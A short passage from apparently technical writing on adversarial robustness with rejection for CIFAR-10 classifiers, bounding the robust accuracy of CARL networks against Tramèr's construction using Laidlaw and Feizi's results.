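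Laidlaw and Feizi's CIFAR-10 results show a similar limit for systems without certificates. If the attack inside the distance rule with γ = 4/255 never missed a nearby boundary, every clean image the system accepted and labeled correctly would also be safe at 8/255, and its robust accuracy with rejection would equal its clean accuracy of 62.9%. A CARL network must label the clean image correctly and withstand every attack, so its robust accuracy cannot exceed its clean accuracy or the share of images on which all six attacks failed. This limits the best of the eight CARL networks to at most 64.4%. Learning where to reject therefore gained at most 1.5 points over Tramèr's construction, although it made the system much faster.
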